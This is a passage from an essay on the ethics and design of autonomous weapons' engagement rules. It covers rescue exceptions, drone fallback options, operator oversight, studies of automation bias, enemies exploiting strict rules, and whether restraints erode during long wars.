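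Lazar argues in *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War* that the duty to protect people close to us can sometimes override the rights of those who must be killed to protect them. On that view, an officer might program an escort drone to fire at a lower level of certainty when his own troops are under attack. McMahan objects that Lazar has not explained how such ties could override the duty not to kill.

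An autonomous weapon changes this debate only when no soldier is in danger. If a robot can approach the building in a soldier's place, Kasher and Yadlin's argument gives no reason to shell the building. But if soldiers are pinned down in the street while the robot approaches, the disagreement remains.

McMahan also distinguishes bystanders from people whom an attack is meant to save. In his example, a government holds 100 innocent prisoners and will kill 50 of them at random. Soldiers can prevent this with an attack that will kill five of the prisoners. The attack raises each prisoner's chance of survival from 50 to 95 per cent, so all of them have reason to want it. McMahan thinks it would be wrong for the soldiers to choose instead an attack that would save the prisoners but kill five neutral bystanders.

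A rule that forbids any attack when civilians are in the blast radius would stop both attacks, and 50 prisoners would die. To apply an exception for rescues, a weapon would have to identify the prisoners, predict what will happen to them and determine whether they stand to benefit. No current sensor can establish these things. In practice, a person would have to decide beforehand that a mission is a rescue and give the weapon different rules for it. A commander could misuse that power by calling ordinary attacks rescues.

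### What each fallback needs

The fallback is what a weapon does when its rules forbid an attack or give no answer. Each option works only under certain conditions.

| Fallback | What it needs | Who is at risk if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire and keep watching | Fuel or battery, and a clear view | People who are under attack in the meantime |
| Return to base | Fuel for the journey back and reliable navigation | Troops near the route or the landing site |
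| Disarm and come down | A fuse that makes the warhead safe and an empty place to land | People below, and anyone who later finds the warhead |
| Ask an operator | A communications link, time, and an operator with useful information | Anyone whom the delay endangers |

Watching is the best choice when more information is likely to arrive, for instance because a truck will soon stop and its passengers will get out. It is a poor choice when the drone's battery will run out first. Returning saves the munition for later use, but the drone has to keep enough power for the flight back. A drone that could fly 40 kilometres one way can go only 20 kilometres out if it has to return, which cuts the area it can reach to a quarter.

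Disarming suits cheap munitions that cannot return. But stricter rules make munitions abandon more attacks, which leaves more warheads on the ground. If the fuse fails to make the warhead safe 1 per cent of the time, 1,000 abandoned attacks will leave about ten live warheads. An army that counts only wrongful engagements will miss the harm to civilians who find these warheads later.

An army can combine these options. A drone might ask an operator, keep watching for two minutes while it waits, and fly home if no answer comes. But none of this helps the convoy in the ambush. If the army cannot count on an operator to answer in time, it must either decide in advance whether the escort drone may fire without one, or send soldiers who can defend the convoy themselves.

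### Asking an operator

Directive 3000.09 allows a weapon to request operator input, but this requires a working communications link. Both armies in Ukraine jam radio signals heavily, so both fly some drones on long fibre-optic cables, which an enemy cannot jam. The cable keeps the operator in control, but it limits the drone's range and can snag or break. As long as jamming is one of the main reasons for wanting autonomous weapons, they will often be unable to reach an operator when they most need one.

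The operator also needs time. A missile that flies just above the sea at 300 metres a second and appears on a ship's radar at 25 kilometres will reach the ship in 83 seconds. If four arrive together, an operator who considers them one by one has about 20 seconds for each. More cautious rules can leave even less time for each decision, because the weapons then refer more cases to the operator. Suppose one operator oversees 50 drones, each drone refers one case every ten minutes, and each case takes 30 seconds to decide. In ten minutes, the operator can decide only 20 of the 50 cases, unless he spends less time on each.

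Armies are under pressure to do the latter. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American corps using the Maven targeting software needed only 20 people to match the performance of a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who said in March 2026 that humans would always decide what to shoot, but that AI could turn processes that took hours or days into seconds. Both of Cooper's claims can be true, but a staff a hundred times smaller has fewer people to notice a mistake.

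### Do operators follow bad advice?

Even with a working link and enough time, an operator may simply agree with the machine. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for excessive reliance on automated advice, and "algorithm aversion" for the opposite tendency to reject advice because it comes from a machine. Recent experiments have found evidence of both.

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people aged 25 or under in nine countries who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or enemy, using a guide to wing and tail shapes. They then usually received a recommendation, which could be wrong, from a source described as an AI or a human analyst, and they could change their answer.

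In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 per cent) and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent). These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested.

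The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This probably exaggerates their distrust. The number of trials is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the participant already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. The comparison between the groups is also limited because the public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

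Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference. In their first experiment, 135 people saw a rapid series of aerial images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember which it had been before deciding whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time. Their initial identifications were right in 72.1 per cent of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

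By contrast, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports that AI advice had no significant effect on whether officer cadets decided correctly. In 2024 the researchers showed 81 Australian cadets videos of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers, and the cadets had to decide whether to fire a simulated remote gun. The advice was labels on some videos that named objects, such as a rifle or a camera, and some of these labels were wrong. The lack of a significant effect may be because the researchers had warned the cadets about mistakes.

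Whether people could check the advice may explain these differences. The Australian cadets could see what the stranger was holding, and the West Point cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. Holbrook's participants could not look at the mark again, and those who changed their minds had been less sure to begin with. An operator who receives one blurred image and a score of 0.6 from a drone is in a similar position. A drone that refers only doubtful cases to its operator will send mostly images like that, so the operator needs another source of information, such as a second camera or a nearby soldier.

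Checking also has to be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help and corrected the AI's mistakes less often when doing so took extra effort. If an operator can approve an attack with one click but has to fill in a form to refuse it, the design encourages approval.

The largest military experiment found aversion to machine advice rather than bias toward it. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested a replica of a real targeting-advice system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*. Participants were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if many civilians might die. Giving them more detail about the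 information closed this gap. Shereshevsky warns that one study has clear limitations, and people may be more careful when they know researchers are watching.

None of these results shows how operators behave late in a long shift. Kahn and colleagues also could not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software raised no alarm. Such errors matter for the escorted convoy because a drone that fails to detect the ambush will not prompt its operator to respond.

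### Hiding behind the rule

An enemy who knows that a weapon will not fire near certain people, buildings or signs has a reason to stay close to them. The law forbids much of this. Under Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, it is perfidy to kill, injure or capture an enemy by making him believe that the law protects you and then betraying that trust, for example by pretending to surrender. Camouflage and decoys are lawful. Article 38 forbids misuse of the red cross, even when it is not used to carry out an attack.

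Article 51 forbids armies to use civilians to shield military targets, but it also says that one side's violation does not release the other from its duties to civilians. If fighters fire from a hospital, the hospital can lose its special protection after a warning, but the patients are still civilians, and the attacker must still count the expected harm to them. McMahan accepts that fighters who deliberately place civilians at risk deserve most of the blame for the harm those civilians suffer, but this does not allow the other side to disregard that harm.

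Defenders of conservative rules reply that law-abiding soldiers face the same problem. This is true of tricks that exploit the law. An army that dropped its restraints whenever an enemy abused them would have none left. But conservative rules also give an enemy cover that the law does not, as with the rocket launcher parked beside an empty school. A 500-metre rule creates a safe circle of about 0.79 square kilometres around each school. Ten such circles could cover almost four-fifths of a town of 10 square kilometres.

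Soldiers are also harder to predict than autonomous weapons. One patrol may recognize a trick that fooled another and warn the rest the same day, but the trick will keep working on a whole fleet of munitions until somebody changes the rule. An army could keep its rules secret, but then enemy soldiers who want to surrender would not know how, and other governments could not check whether the rules are as strict as the army claims.

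Rules that reward fighters for hiding among civilians may endanger those civilians. If fighters move next to a school because drones will not attack there, the children are in more danger from artillery and from the other side's older weapons. Shereshevsky raises this problem about his own proposal, which would presume AI-assisted strikes illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed limit. He says the limit would succeed only if it did not encourage defenders to place more of their forces among civilians.

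### Whether strict rules survive a long war

An army may never find out that its drone killed a farmer by mistake. It is more likely to learn that a drone held fire and let an enemy gun crew escape, because that crew may shell its soldiers the next morning. At the ratio Khan and Gopal found between actual and acknowledged cases in Iraq, a commander whose forces had killed civilians in 31 strikes would have a record of about one. He would probably conclude that his rules were too strict, even if they were too loose.

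General McChrystal's limits on air strikes in Afghanistan drew this kind of complaint. In February 2010, a defence analyst wrote in the New York Times that the effort to avoid killing civilians had gone too far. Lewis's later study found no apparent rise in friendly casualties. David Petraeus, who replaced McChrystal that summer, kept most of the restrictions and forbade junior commanders to tighten them without his approval. In 2017, US defence secretary Jim Mattis told Congress that he had dropped a rule that let aircraft attack the Taliban only when they were close to Afghan or American forces. Civilian deaths from international air strikes rose sharply over the next two years, although the number of strikes also rose.

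Israel loosened its limits much faster. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that within hours of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the Israeli military allowed officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had approved many strikes only if they expected no civilian deaths. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said they were lawful. It tightened some of them in November 2023. Early reports blamed AI for the speed of the campaign and said that officers took only seconds to approve targets proposed by Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected fighters. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that commanders' use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence they had chosen to accept.

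Software can also increase the pressure to attack. Shereshevsky gives the example of human analysts who find 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. In the past, armies left many lawful targets alone partly because they could not find or reach them all. Without that practical limit, only deliberate rules restrain them. He argues that hostility weakens this restraint, but says researchers still need to find out whether armies without the software would cause much less destruction.

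Neither army in Ukraine publishes the settings of its drones, so the clearest public evidence there concerns landmines. In November 2024, the United States agreed to supply Ukraine with anti-personnel mines, reversing a 2022 policy that restricted their use to the Korean peninsula. American officials said that the mines would stop working within two weeks, when their batteries ran out, and that Ukraine had promised not to use them in populated areas. Under pressure, Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations under the Ottawa ban on such mines. The time limit remained, perhaps because a mine that works for only two weeks still meets most of the army's needs.

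War can also make rules stricter, usually when someone with influence over the army suffers from its mistakes. The US Air Force forbade Patriot batteries to fire without its permission after Patriots had killed allied airmen. McChrystal tightened his rules when civilian deaths were reducing the Afghan support that the coalition needed. Farmers on the enemy's side of the front have no such influence, so a rule that protects them is likely to last only if someone outside the units that want to fire must agree before it is loosened.
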